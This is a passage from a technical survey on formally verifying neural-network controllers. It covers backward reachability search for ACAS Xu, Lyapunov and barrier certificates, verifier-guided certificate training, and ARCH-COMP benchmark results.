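The method works for any architecture because the program only runs the network. If the program runs the same software as the aircraft, floating-point errors cannot invalidate the result. However, the controller becomes slightly coarser because it gives the same output everywhere within a cell. Jia and Rinard consider this acceptable for ACAS Xu because looking up the nearest table entry had already worked well in simulations. They checked only open-loop properties.

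### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran applied rounding in the closed loop and combined it with a search that starts from the unsafe states. This combination saves work. For example, suppose a vehicle moves one metre left or right at each control step, and the road ends 3 metres to the right of its centre. The controller rounds the vehicle's position to the middle of a one-metre cell.

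A vehicle that has just left the road on the right is between 3 and 4 metres out. One step earlier, it was between 2 and 3 metres out and moved right. The program therefore runs the network once, at 2.5 metres. If the network commands a move to the left, no vehicle can leave the road on that side. If it commands a move to the right, the program goes back another step and runs the network at 1.5 metres. The network's behaviour in the middle of the road matters only if the search gets that far.

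Searching backwards is usually difficult when the controller is a network. Rober, Everett and How (2022), in *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops*, point out that traditional methods for plants without networks can switch between forward and backward analysis with a change of variables. This is less straightforward with a network, because many different inputs can produce the same output, and finding all of them is a hard problem in itself. Bak and Tran avoid having to find them because ACAS Xu has only five advisories. Their program assumes one of the five, reverses the motion of the aircraft under that advisory, and then runs the network forwards to check whether the network would have given that advisory.

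The full procedure has four steps:

1. Cut the unsafe states into small sets. Each set combines a range of positions, speeds and headings with one possible last advisory, and with one of two flight cases: the aircraft are at the same altitude, or their vertical separation is shrinking.
2. Move a set back by one second. The last advisory fixes the turn rate, and at a fixed turn rate the motion is a linear map that the program can invert exactly.
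3. For each of the five advisories that could have come before the last one, select the matching network and run it once for every grid cell that the earlier set overlaps. Keep the cells where it gives the last advisory.
4. If a kept cell lies more than 60,760 feet from the intruder, where the system is not yet active, report a path from a permitted starting state to a collision. Otherwise, return to step 2 with the kept cells.

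When the network gives the right advisory in every overlapping cell, the program keeps the set whole, which limits the number of branches. If every branch runs out of cells, no path leads to a collision.

### What the search proves

Bak and Tran prove that if the search finds no path, the closed loop with rounding is safe. The proof does not establish whether the original network is safe. In the road example, the network might command left at 2.5 metres but right at 2.1. The rounded controller then keeps the vehicle on the road, while the original one moves it off the road, from 2.1 to 3.1 metres. An engineer who wants the guarantee has to build the rounding into the machine. The controller then behaves like a large lookup table, but needs only as much storage as the networks.

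A path to a collision in the rounded system may not exist in the original system, so the program simulates the original from a starting state taken from that path. If no collision occurs, it makes the grid finer and tries again. Bak and Tran prove that this process ends with either a safety proof for the rounded system or a real collision in the original.

The argument again relies on inverting the motion. Suppose a small ball of starting states all lead to a collision through the same sequence of advisories. Because the motion is invertible, the states they reach fill a region with some volume. Once the program cuts the unsafe states finely enough, one of the pieces lies entirely inside that region, and tracing it back gives a starting state that really leads to a collision. If there is no such ball, the argument relies instead on the finite precision of computer numbers, and the search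 could take impractically long.

### Near-collisions in ACAS Xu

Bak and Tran assumed, in the system's favour, that the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows each advisory exactly and immediately. They began with a grid spacing of 500 feet for position, 100 feet per second for speed and 1.5 degrees for heading. That gives 4 position cells, 11 speed ranges for the aircraft, 12 for the intruder, 240 headings, 5 last advisories and 2 flight cases, which multiply to 1,267,200 starting sets.

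The search usually took less than a minute to find a near-collision that also occurred with the original networks. In one example, an intruder flying at 1,113 feet per second approaches an aircraft flying at 140 feet per second. The system advises a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the two aircraft still pass within 309 feet of each other. Giving the system a longer range might prevent this.

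Another case is more worrying because the system causes the near-collision. The intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 feet per second, and the aircraft, flying at 114 feet per second, is already moving away from the intruder's path. The system then advises a long right turn that brings the aircraft back into the path, and the two come within 254 feet of each other.

Many of the failures involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried to prove safety for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. They halved the position and speed spacings, and the program checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes and proved the rounded system safe. The range cannot extend much lower because the original system has a near-collision at 964 feet per second.

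The proof has a gap, because the model checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft meeting head-on in the model approach each other at 1,000 to 2,400 feet per second, so they can fly through the unsafe circle, which is only 1,000 feet across, between two checks. Bak and Tran say that standard methods for enlarging the sets could extend the analysis to continuous time. The near-collisions they found are valid without this extension.

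They also analysed the ACAS Xu networks at the two fixed speeds used in the HorizontalCAS study. The HorizontalCAS proof took 227 CPU-hours. The ACAS Xu proof took 60.6 seconds on a cloud machine with 128 virtual CPUs, or at most about 2.2 CPU-hours. That is roughly a hundred times less computation, even though the ACAS Xu networks have about twice as many neurons per layer. But the two proofs cover different systems and give different guarantees. The HorizontalCAS proof holds for networks without rounding, so some of the factor of 100 comes from proving something easier in the ACAS Xu case.

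Random simulation is the obvious cheap alternative for finding failures. Bak and Tran ran 150 million simulations for each flight case, under the same ideal assumptions:

| | Same altitude | Vertical separation shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| Near-collisions per 1.5 million simulations | 17 | 0.07 |
| Fastest aircraft in a simulated near-collision (ft/s) | 452 | 343 |
| Fastest aircraft in a near-collision found by backward search (ft/s) | 882 | 964 |

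When the vertical separation between the aircraft was shrinking, 150 million simulations produced only about seven near-collisions. When the aircraft were at the same altitude, every simulated near-collision involved an intruder flying faster than 900 feet per second, but the backward search found one with an intruder flying at 390 feet per second. An engineer who relied on the simulations could wrongly conclude that only very fast intruders are dangerous.

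### Backward steps without rounding

Most controllers output continuous commands such as a steering angle, so a program cannot try them all. In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) instead use optimisation to find a box containing every state from which the plant might enter the unsafe set. They then repeat the calculation inside that box, where the approximations of the network and plant are tighter. Because each backward step takes longer than a forward one, they work forwards from the starting states for most of the horizon and backwards only for the last few steps. If the forward and backward sets do not meet, and no earlier forward set touches an unsafe state, the loop is safe.

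On a 50-step unicycle problem, 47 forward steps and 3 backward ones took 409 seconds with the largest network, compared with 2,928 seconds for forward steps alone. On an easy problem with a moving cart, the combination was about three times slower. For an aircraft's attitude control, it was about 1.7 times faster at proving that the aircraft avoids unsafe states, but slower at proving that it reaches its goal. Backward steps therefore help most when the forward calculation is slow.

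### Verifying a controller that uses a camera

Rounding doesn't work when the input is an image. Even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be 2¹⁰²⁴ possible 32 by 32 images. A more basic problem is that nobody can write down the set of images a camera might produce in a given state.

Cai and colleagues replace the camera with a second network that generates images from the state and a few extra numbers, which represent everything else that affects the image, such as the weather. Joining the generator to the controller gives a single network with only a few inputs, which a verifier can handle. The guarantees cover every image the generator can produce, but not necessarily the images from a real camera.

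One of their test systems is a car that brakes for a stopped vehicle. They divide distances from 0 to 60 metres and speeds from 0 to 30 metres per second into 100 ranges each, giving 10,000 cells. The plant function forms the last layer of the network, so each query concerns the next state and not just the braking command. This removes the error from treating the state and the command as independent. The calculation still introduces error by rounding every set of next states up to whole cells.

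That error can be very large. A car in the slowest row of cells travels at no more than 0.3 metres per second, so it moves at most 1.5 centimetres in one 0.05-second control step. But if it starts at the edge of its cell, it crosses into the next one, and the calculation then treats all 0.6 metres of that cell as reachable. After 99 steps, the reachable cells can extend from the far end of the road to the obstacle, although the car could have moved only 1.5 metres.

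Rounding the speed can also hide the effect of braking. Suppose the brakes reduce the speed by 0.15 metres per second at each step. After one step, some cars in the slowest row are still moving, so the calculation again allows speeds up to 0.3. If the calculation rounded only after two steps, every car in that row would have stopped.

### Several control steps in one query

Cai and colleagues therefore use unrolling, which joins two or three copies of the generator, controller and plant end to end and rounds only after the last copy. The combined network is harder to verify, partly because each copy adds four inputs for the generator. The program also needs shorter queries, because a three-step query does not show whether the car has hit the obstacle after one or two steps.

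Once the program knows which cells can lead to which others, it works backwards. It marks the unsafe cells, then every cell that can lead to a marked cell, and so on until nothing changes. Cars that start in any unmarked cell are safe for all time. These are the results for a convolutional controller, a common type of image network, running at three different rates:

| Control steps per second | Cells unsafe in simulation | Proved safe, one step | Proved safe, two steps | Proved safe, three steps | Undecided after three |
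|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3,463 | 0 | 384 | 2,669 | 3,868 |
| 10 | 3,521 | 390 | 2,892 | 5,739 | 740 |
| 5 | 3,617 | 2,859 | 5,883 | 6,035 | 348 |

At 10 control steps per second, the one-step method took 125 GPU-hours, the two-step method 169 and the three-step method 374. These hours are approximate because they combine work on different machines. The three-step method proved almost 15 times as many cells safe as the one-step method, with three times as much computing. A verifier three times as fast would have finished the one-step analysis sooner but still proved only 390 cells safe on this grid.

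Unrolling was less worthwhile for the taxiing aircraft. With one step per query, the analysis took 51 hours and showed that the aircraft settles into a region of 383 cells near the centre of the runway. With two steps, the region shrank to 240 cells, but the analysis took 3,955 hours, about 77 times as long. In that time, the one-step method could have checked a grid almost nine times finer along each axis, if the time per cell stayed the same. Cai and colleagues do not test whether the finer grid would have been more accurate.

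### How many steps to combine

The best number of steps per query depends on how quickly query time grows as each query covers more steps. Sidrane and Tumova (2024) note in *TTT* that this growth is exponential in the worst case. Earlier work mixed long and short queries by hand. *OVERT*, for instance, describes using nine fast one-step calculations and then a slow query that spans most of the same period. The one-step sets are loose, but they limit the states that the slow query has to consider.

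Sidrane and Tumova automate the choice. Their program tries queries of one step, two steps and so on from the starting states, until it estimates that a longer query would exceed the time budget. It then covers the rest of the horizon in jumps of the longest length that fit the budget. On four test problems, the program reached about the same accuracy as hand-tuned mixtures in 20 to 70 percent less time.

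A faster verifier makes longer queries practical. *Closing the Loop*, by Akinwande and colleagues, presents CLIPPER, a tool that starts with one-step queries and combines steps only where a safety check fails. It calculates linear bounds on a GPU, much as α,β-CROWN does. On the unicycle problem, CLIPPER took 79 seconds, while two older tools that also combine steps but use mixed-integer programming took 3,941 and 16,348 seconds.

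Exact methods need more computation with every added step. In *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, Zhang and Xu (2026) compute a set that pairs each starting state with the state it leads to, so they can use the same set forward or backward. They find out which neurons are undecided using fast linear bounds on a GPU. Each undecided neuron adds a yes-or-no variable at every control step. To keep the set manageable, they can limit the number of these variables and approximate the remaining neurons more loosely.

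### The speed that is still necessary

Bak and Tran proved a closed loop safe without a neural network verifier, so the third premise is false as literally stated. Their method still needs to run networks quickly. Each of the 3.7 million cases in the fast-aircraft proof required at least five network runs, one for each possible earlier advisory, so the total was at least 18 million. Halving every grid spacing multiplies the number of starting sets by 32. This growth is tolerable for a while if each run takes a microsecond, but at a millisecond per run it would soon make a finer grid impractical.

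Unrolling needs a verifier that is fast on hard queries. The one-step analysis of the braking car averaged 45 GPU-seconds per cell, and the three-step analysis averaged more than two minutes. When Cai and colleagues replaced the convolutional networks with larger transformer networks, the three-step analysis took 3,609 hours and proved about the same number of cells safe. Adding a third state variable, also divided into 100 ranges, to the original system would increase its 374 GPU-hours to about 37,400, or more than four years on a single GPU, even if no query became harder.

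## Invariants, barrier functions and Lyapunov functions

Propagation, unrolling and backward search all follow the closed loop through time. A certificate is instead a set or function that satisfies a condition about a single control step. If the condition holds throughout a region of states, the guarantee holds for all future time. Checking the condition looks like one query, but in practice it often takes many, partly because that query is hard and partly because the first candidate certificates usually fail.

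### Three kinds of certificate

An inductive invariant is a set S of states with three properties:

1. Every starting state is in S.
2. No unsafe state is in S.
3. For every x in S, the next state f(x, π(x)) is also in S.

The machine starts in S, and every step that begins in S ends in S, so the machine never leaves. Since S contains no unsafe state, the machine is safe for all time.

The set of all safe states usually isn't invariant. A braking car is safe as long as the gap to the obstacle is positive, but a car that is one metre from the obstacle and travelling at 20 metres per second is about to leave the safe set. The set of states in which the gap exceeds the stopping distance v²/(2b) is invariant, provided the controller starts full braking in time and never speeds up.

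The final set of marked cells in a successful tabulation is also an inductive invariant. The program finds it without an engineer's help, but only after querying every cell.

A barrier function describes the set by a formula. It is a function B of the state for which

- B(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state
- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state
- whenever B(x) ≤ 0, also B(f(x, π(x))) ≤ 0.

The states with B(x) ≤ 0 then form an inductive invariant, which can have a curved boundary. This helps with the plant that rotates its state by 45 degrees at each step. No box is an invariant of that plant, because the rotation moves the box's corners outside it. But B(x) = x₁² + x₂² − 1 is a barrier function if all starting states lie within distance 1 of the origin and all unsafe states lie farther out. Rotation doesn't change a state's distance from the origin, so the value of B never changes.

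A Lyapunov function proves that the machine settles at a target state x\*. It is a continuous function V that is zero at x\*, positive everywhere else, and shrinks by at least a fixed fraction κ at each step:

V(f(x, π(x))) ≤ (1 − κ) V(x)

After t steps, V is at most (1 − κ)ᵗ times its starting value. This bound tends to zero, so the state approaches x\*. In the one-variable example where each step halves the state, V(x) = |x| works with κ = 0.5. The rotating plant has a barrier function but no Lyapunov function, because its state never settles.

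Verifiers expect a box of inputs, and the inequality rarely holds on a whole box. Li and colleagues therefore ask the verifier to prove that every x in a box satisfies at least one of two statements:

- V(x) ≥ ρ
- V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ) V(x), and the next state x⁺ is still in the box.

The states in the box with V(x) < ρ then form an inductive invariant, and the machine converges to the target from every one of them. The next state x⁺ must stay in the box because the machine could otherwise jump to a state where nobody has checked V.

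The same approach handles bounded disturbances. Suppose wind can add up to ν to V at each step, so that V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ) V(x) + ν. If ν is at most κρ, then V(x) ≤ ρ implies V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)ρ + κρ = ρ. The machine stays in the set, although it may no longer settle exactly at the target. The verifier has to treat the disturbance as an extra input, so it has more dimensions to split.

### Reusing a proof about the plant

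Control engineers already have invariants for many machines. VerSAILLE, the method of Teuber and colleagues, turns such a result into a condition on the network alone. For a car that follows another car, it works like this:

1. An engineer describes the plant in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for programs that contain differential equations. In place of the network, the description has a control envelope, a rule that permits several commands in each state. This envelope always permits full braking, and it permits other accelerations only under conditions on the distance and the relative speed.
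2. The engineer proves in the theorem prover KeYmaera X that no controller within the envelope ever causes a collision. The proof uses an inductive invariant.
3. A method called ModelPlex converts the envelope into a formula that relates each state to its permitted commands.
4. A neural network verifier checks that, in every state of the invariant, the network's command satisfies the formula.

If the last check succeeds, the safety proof also applies to the network. This check involves neither the differential equations nor time.

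The check is still awkward for ordinary verifiers, because most accept only linear constraints in a fixed format. The formula contains nonlinear constraints and can combine its inequalities with any arrangement of "and" and "or". The formulas for aircraft collision avoidance contain up to 112 different inequalities.

Teuber and colleagues wrote a second procedure, Mosaic, to translate the formula into queries of that kind. It first encloses every curved limit between straight segments. It then divides the inputs into pieces on which the same straight limits apply and gathers all the forbidden outputs for each piece into one query. In their illustration, seven forbidden regions lie above three overlapping input ranges. A simple translation would make seven queries and analyse some inputs three times, while Mosaic makes three queries and analyses each input once.

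Replacing curved limits with straight segments can cause false alarms, so Mosaic rechecks every counterexample. Near a counterexample, a ReLU network is a linear function plus a constant, so an exact solver can test the original curved limits there with variables only for the network's inputs, not its neurons. This recheck makes the procedure complete, provided the verifier it calls is complete.

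The grouping saves far more time than a faster verifier could. For the collision avoidance networks, Teuber and colleagues calculate that a simple translation could produce up to 39 trillion queries, but Mosaic produced about 19,000. At one millisecond per query, 39 trillion queries would take more than 1,200 years, and 19,000 would take 19 seconds.

The actual queries took much longer than a millisecond. Teuber and colleagues analysed eight networks, each with 270 ReLU neurons, that tell a pilot to climb or descend. There is one network for each previous advisory. They took the envelope and the invariant from an earlier published proof about the aircraft. The analysis ran on a laptop processor and covered intruders in level flight, relative altitudes of up to 8,000 feet and 6 to 40 seconds until a possible collision.

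| Previous advisory | Result | Time (hours) | Counterexample regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 | none |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 | none |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 |
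| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 |

The unsafe networks took longest because the program listed every region that contains a counterexample. It found the first counterexample within 1.4 hours for every unsafe network, and within about two and a half minutes for one of them. An engineer could use the full list to retrain a network or to decide where a backup controller should take over. The proof for "do not climb" needed the exact solver because the straight segments alone produced false alarms.

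Like the earlier proof, the two safety proofs ignore the advisory "clear of conflict", so a network that gave no warning when one was needed would still pass. They also apply only to intruders in level flight. When Teuber and colleagues let the intruder climb or descend, they found counterexamples for these two networks as well.

Analyzing the cruise control networks took 47 to 300 seconds, depending on their size and on how finely Mosaic approximated the curves. In a third case study, a network that steered an airship through changing winds performed very well in tests with random wind, but the analysis found it unsafe in large parts of the state space because certain unlikely gusts could make it fail.

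VerSAILLE works only for plants with a known invariant and envelope. Teuber and colleagues say the main obstacle to further case studies is that few networks are safe for unlimited time.

### Dividing an invariant into boxes

Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, start from a candidate invariant and check whether it is inductive. The obvious way is to write the network, the plant and the candidate as one large formula and give it to a general-purpose solver. They instead separate the network from the plant and let a different program handle each:

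1. Begin with the candidate as a single box.
2. Use the bounding engine of α,β-CROWN to find a range that contains every command the network can give in the box.
3. Use the solver Z3 to check whether every state in the box, combined with every command in the range, leads back into the candidate. If so, the box is finished.
4. If every such combination leads out of the candidate, report that the candidate is not inductive.
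5. Otherwise, cut the box in half along every axis and repeat the procedure on each part.

The bounding engine analyzes the network without the plant, and Z3 receives only a range of commands in place of the network's neurons. As in the earlier one-variable example, a range alone is a loose bound, so the boxes have to be small.

In their test problem, a point moves through a two-dimensional maze. At each step its coordinates change by a tenth of the network's two outputs. The candidate was a rectangle that contains all the starting positions and lies inside the safe area.

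| Neurons in each of two layers | Single formula (s) | Box by box (s) | Network queries | Inductive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 52 | 0.73 | 49 | yes |
| 48 | 410 | 0.52 | 41 | yes |
| 56 | 1,204 | 0.42 | 33 | yes |
| 64 | over 3,600 | 0.76 | 61 | yes |
| 128 | over 3,600 | 2.21 | 160 | no |
| 1,024 | over 3,600 | 1.94 | 153 | yes |

Zhou and Tripakis stopped the single-formula method after an hour. They also ran a version in which noise weakens each movement by up to half, and there the box-by-box method proved the rectangle inductive for all nine retrained networks in at most 5.2 seconds.

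The reduction from over an hour to two seconds is due more to the weakness of the single-formula method than to the strength of certificates. Z3 was not built for neural networks, and the propagation tool NNV computed 50 steps for the largest network in a few seconds. However, NNV's result covers only those 50 steps, and NNV failed on some of the other networks because its sets grew too large. The invariant takes a similar amount of computation and gives a guarantee with no time limit.

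The 153 queries are also far fewer than the million that tabulation needed for the mountain car, which has two state variables as well. Much of the difference arises because Zhou and Tripakis supplied the candidate by hand. Their program doesn't look for a better one if that candidate fails. For the network with 128 neurons per layer, the negative result rules out only this rectangle, so some other set might still prove the controller safe.

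Nor would the count stay small with more state variables, because each cut would then produce many more boxes.

### Why one condition becomes many boxes

When an engineer submits the whole certificate condition as one query, the verifier still splits the region internally. α,β-CROWN, for example, treats the plant, the controller and the Lyapunov function as one long calculation and then splits the region as usual. The work is similar to checking a table with tens of thousands of cells.

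Verifying a Lyapunov condition requires especially small cells near the target. For example, let the plant be x⁺ = x + u with u = −0.5x and V(x) = |x|, so the target is zero. If the verifier bounds x and u separately on a cell from a to b, with 0 < a < b, its upper bound on the next state is b − a/2, while V(x) may be as low as a. It can therefore prove that V decreases only if b − a/2 < a, or b < 1.5a. A cell from 0.8 to 1 meets this condition, but a cell with the same ratio closer to the target spans only 0.008 to 0.01. Covering the states from 1 down to 0.01 takes 12 cells, covering them down to 0.0001 takes 23, and no finite number of these cells reaches zero.

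Bounding the plant and the network together allows larger boxes, but the difficulty at the target remains because V and the amount by which it can shrink both go to zero there. Li and colleagues therefore allow a tiny tolerance in the inequality or leave out a small neighbourhood of the target. If they leave out the neighbourhood, the proof shows that the machine comes close to the target, but not that it reaches it.

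The 2026 competition included such queries in its LSNC-ReLU benchmark, which concerns a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane and has six state variables. In each of the 80 instances, the verifier must decide whether a Lyapunov condition holds in a ring-shaped region between two values of V. The time limit averaged about half a minute per instance. The condition was true in 68 instances and false in 12. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80. No other tool proved any of the true instances.

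The best verifiers can now quickly check a Lyapunov condition in six dimensions, but most others cannot check one within the time limit.

### Training a certificate

For most new controllers nobody knows a certificate, so engineers train one, often as a second neural network. The standard procedure is counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, or CEGIS:

1. Train a candidate on sample states, with a penalty wherever it violates the conditions.
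2. Ask a verifier to check the conditions over the whole region.
3. If the verifier finds a counterexample, add it to the training data and return to step 1. If the verifier proves the conditions, stop.

Correctness depends only on the verifier, so the training does not have to be precise. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) notes that combining an imprecise learner with an exact verifier is unintuitive but works on many different problems. The tool FOSSIL uses this combination to produce both certificates and controllers.

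*Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) applies the same loop to an easier goal. The verifier only has to prove that the trained function's error is small enough, not that it is zero. From this, the method derives sets guaranteed to contain all the dangerous states, or to contain only dangerous states.

Each time a candidate fails, the loop needs another full check. *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports that a single check of a fairly small network could take more than two hours for a system with only four state variables. Each check also returned just one counterexample, while a newly trained candidate usually had a great many. At two hours per check, a loop of 50 rounds would take more than four days.

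Yang and colleagues reduce the number of verifier checks by first running a search that takes less compute. The search follows gradients from many states at once to find counterexamples in batches, and the program trains on them until the search finds almost none. The program calls the verifier only after that, and returns to the search if the verifier finds a counterexample that the search missed.

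The certificate is a function V that satisfies two of the barrier conditions: every state where V is zero or less is safe, and from any such state, V is still zero or less after the next step. The controller can therefore start safely from any state where V is zero or less.

These two conditions both hold if V is positive everywhere, because the region is then empty and contains no state that could violate them. Training on counterexamples pushes V towards this unwanted solution. In some of Yang and colleagues' experiments, the region shrank until it disappeared. To counteract this, they look for safe states just outside the region from which the machine enters it in one step. Such states are also safe forever, so the training adds them to the region.

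They also make each check faster. Their verifier splits the problem into cases by which neurons are active, as Reluplex does, so its running time depends on how many linear pieces the network has. During training, they penalise the network when neighbouring states activate different neurons. This reduces the number of pieces, though the network may fit the data slightly less well.

With these changes, the method produced verified certificates for all nine control tasks, which have two to six state variables. Most earlier methods had worked only on tasks with fewer than four. Some had handled a six-dimensional quadrotor or humanoid, but their training took hours and the resulting regions were small.

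### The cersyve benchmark

Yang and colleagues turned their certificates into a benchmark called cersyve, which was part of the competition's regular track in 2026. It includes two versions of each task's certificate, from before and after the counterexample training. Each query covers the entire state space and uses a single network that combines the certificate, the controller and the plant. The 2026 edition used 12 of these networks, with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters each, and the time limit averaged about a minute and a half.

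Ladner and colleagues' totals imply that α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT each settled all 12 instances, with six proofs and six counterexamples, and that PyRAT settled 11. One would expect this even split if the early versions were faulty and the later ones correct.

If each check finishes within a minute and a half, 50 rounds of the loop take at most 75 minutes, instead of four days at two hours each. The comparison is rough, because the competition ran on a GPU and used different networks from the one that took two hours. Some of the certificates also come from a training method that makes them easier to verify.

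Both competition benchmarks simplify the plant. In LSNC-ReLU, a small ReLU network replaces the quadrotor's equations of motion. Yang and colleagues' method likewise needs a piecewise linear plant function, so they train a network to provide one. The proofs therefore apply to the approximation. To extend them to the real machine, an engineer has to bound the approximation error and prove the conditions with enough margin to cover it.

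### Training with the verifier's own bounds

Certified training changes the learner's objective. CEGIS removes individual counterexamples, but even when none remain, the verifier's bounds may be too loose to prove the network correct. Li and colleagues list this as a weakness of CEGIS, along with its frequent need for a specially designed starting network.

Their remedy uses the fact that α,β-CROWN computes its bounds with ordinary matrix operations. A training program can therefore calculate how each bound would change if it adjusted the network's weights. Suppose the condition is that g(x) must be positive everywhere. The procedure is as follows:

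1. Divide the region into boxes.
2. For each box, compute a lower bound on g. If the bound is negative, its size is the penalty for that box.
3. Adjust the weights of the certificate, and of the controller too if desired, to reduce the average penalty.
4. If the bound for a box stays negative, cut the box into smaller ones and continue.

When every bound is positive, the program has proved the condition on every box. It can also keep training on individual counterexamples, which are easier to find in small boxes.

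On the quadrotor, this produced a model that was five times faster to verify than one trained with CEGIS. The final check is quicker because much of the computation happens during training, when the program repeatedly computes bounds for boxes as the weights change. This is practical only because computing a bound takes about as long as computing a gradient. If the verifier took one second per box, a single pass over 10,000 boxes would take almost three hours, and training requires many passes.

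## Which safety properties present speeds allow

The broadest test of closed-loop verification is ARCH-COMP, an annual competition in which developers run their tools on the same problems and the same server. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers four tools that attempted twelve problems. All four propagate sets of states forward in time. Most of the plants obey differential equations, so the sets also cover the moments between control steps. The controllers have at most a thousand neurons.

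The table shows how many seconds three of the tools took to prove a property for every starting state. "Unknown" means the tool reached no answer, and a dash means the developers listed no result.

| Problem | State variables | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
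| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 30 | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 30 | 412 | 135 | unknown |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 20 | unknown | 67 | 825 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | 33 | 3,466 | unknown |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 500 | 227, smaller starting set | unknown | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | unknown | – | unknown |

The fourth tool, immrax, solves a different version of the problems, in which the network updates its command continuously.

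### Longer horizons

The time horizons in the competition range from 0.4 to 40 seconds, and a proof guarantees nothing beyond its horizon. A guarantee for all time requires an invariant or a certificate.

Verification time seems to depend more on the number of control steps than on how many seconds the property covers. In one problem, a cart on a spring carries a swinging weight, and the network moves the weight to steady the cart. The state has to stay within fixed limits for 20 seconds, but the network runs only once a second. CROWN-Reach proved this in 2.9 seconds, CORA in 9 and JuliaReach in 66.

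The cart-pole problem lasts half as long but has 25 times as many steps. A network running every 0.02 seconds balances a pole on a moving cart. After 8 seconds, the cart's position and the pole's angle and angular velocity must all be within 0.001 of their targets and stay there for another 2 seconds. CORA proved this only after its developers shrank every side of the starting box to 40 percent of its length, which leaves 2.6 percent of the volume. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that frequent control steps make the computed sets looser. The narrow target probably adds to the difficulty.

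### Larger starting sets

The double pendulum has two links joined end to end, with a controlled torque on each. Both angles and both angular velocities can start anywhere between 1 and 1.3, and all four must stay between −1.7 and 2 for one second. CORA returned "unknown" after 5.6 seconds. CROWN-Reach split the set of starting states into 225 pieces and proved the property in 67 seconds, while JuliaReach used 72 pieces and took almost 14 minutes.

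A small starting set can make a proof almost immediate. The competition's version of VerticalCAS lasts ten seconds and starts with altitudes that span 4 feet and one of four exact climb rates. The developers replaced the pilot's free choice of acceleration with one of two fixed rules. CORA settled all eight combinations of climb rate and rule in a total of 0.7 seconds, three as safe and five as unsafe. Julian and Kochenderfer's table took 5.54 CPU-hours, but it covered every encounter in a grid over the whole VerticalCAS state space.

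Nobody solved the docking problem, in which a small spacecraft approaches another one. Its speed in metres per second must never exceed 0.2 + 0.002054 times its distance in metres. It starts 70 to 106 metres away along each of two axes, with a speed of up to 0.28 metres per second along each. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear speed limit. The starting set probably contributes too, because at its nearest corner the spacecraft can already be moving at 0.396 metres per second, where the limit is 0.403. The computed sets therefore start less than 2 percent below the limit. JuliaReach completed the proof in about 7 seconds after its developers halved the range of starting velocities.

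### More state variables

The quadrotor has 12 state variables: three positions, three velocities, three angles and three rotation rates. Its network has three hidden layers of 64 neurons and runs every 0.1 seconds. Each position and velocity starts between −0.4 and 0.4. The quadrotor has to climb to an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 and stay there, within a horizon of 5 seconds.

CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach took 58 minutes because it cut the starting box into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach's sets were too loose, and it succeeded only for a box with sides a hundred times shorter, which took about 10 seconds. Covering the original box would require a trillion boxes of that size, and checking them all at the same speed would take about 300,000 years. Slightly larger boxes might also work, but a faster computer alone would not make this approach feasible.

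These results show that propagation can work with 12 state variables, which are too many for a fine grid. However, the angles and rotation rates all start at exactly zero, so the starting set has only six dimensions.

The competition's airplane problem also has 12 state variables, but its property is false. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach each found a violation in 2 to 7 seconds.

### Controllers that are easier to verify

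The two navigation controllers have the same size and the same task. A robot starts in a small square and must steer around an obstacle to be in a goal region after 6 seconds. One network was trained on individual states by ordinary reinforcement learning. The other was trained on whole sets of states, so its training accounted for small differences in the state. CORA verified the first network in 412 seconds and the second in 2.3 seconds, which is about 180 times faster and a larger speedup than most improvements to a verifier give.

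Network size also affects what can be proved. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) compares controllers of different sizes that imitate an expert. Larger networks followed the expert more closely, and their true reachable sets were smaller. But their computed reachable sets were larger because the verifier's bounds became looser. An engineer who wants a proof may therefore prefer a smaller network that performs slightly worse.

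### Does the network or the plant take more time?

At each control step, a propagation tool first bounds the network's output and then encloses the plant's motion until the next step, as *POLAR-Express* (2023) describes. A faster network verifier speeds up only the first task.

Many tools do the second task with Taylor models. A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval wide enough to cover the polynomial's error. The tool divides each control step into shorter time steps, computes a polynomial for each, and checks that the interval covers the error. If it does not, the tool widens the interval and tries again.

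The competition reports don't give separate times for the two tasks, but comparing two years gives some indication of the split. The problems and hardware were the same in both years (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*). Between the two competitions, JuliaReach's developers rewrote its Taylor-model libraries, which handle the plant.

| Problem | JuliaReach, 2025 (s) | JuliaReach, 2026 (s) |
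|---|---|---|
| Double pendulum | 2,399 | 825 |
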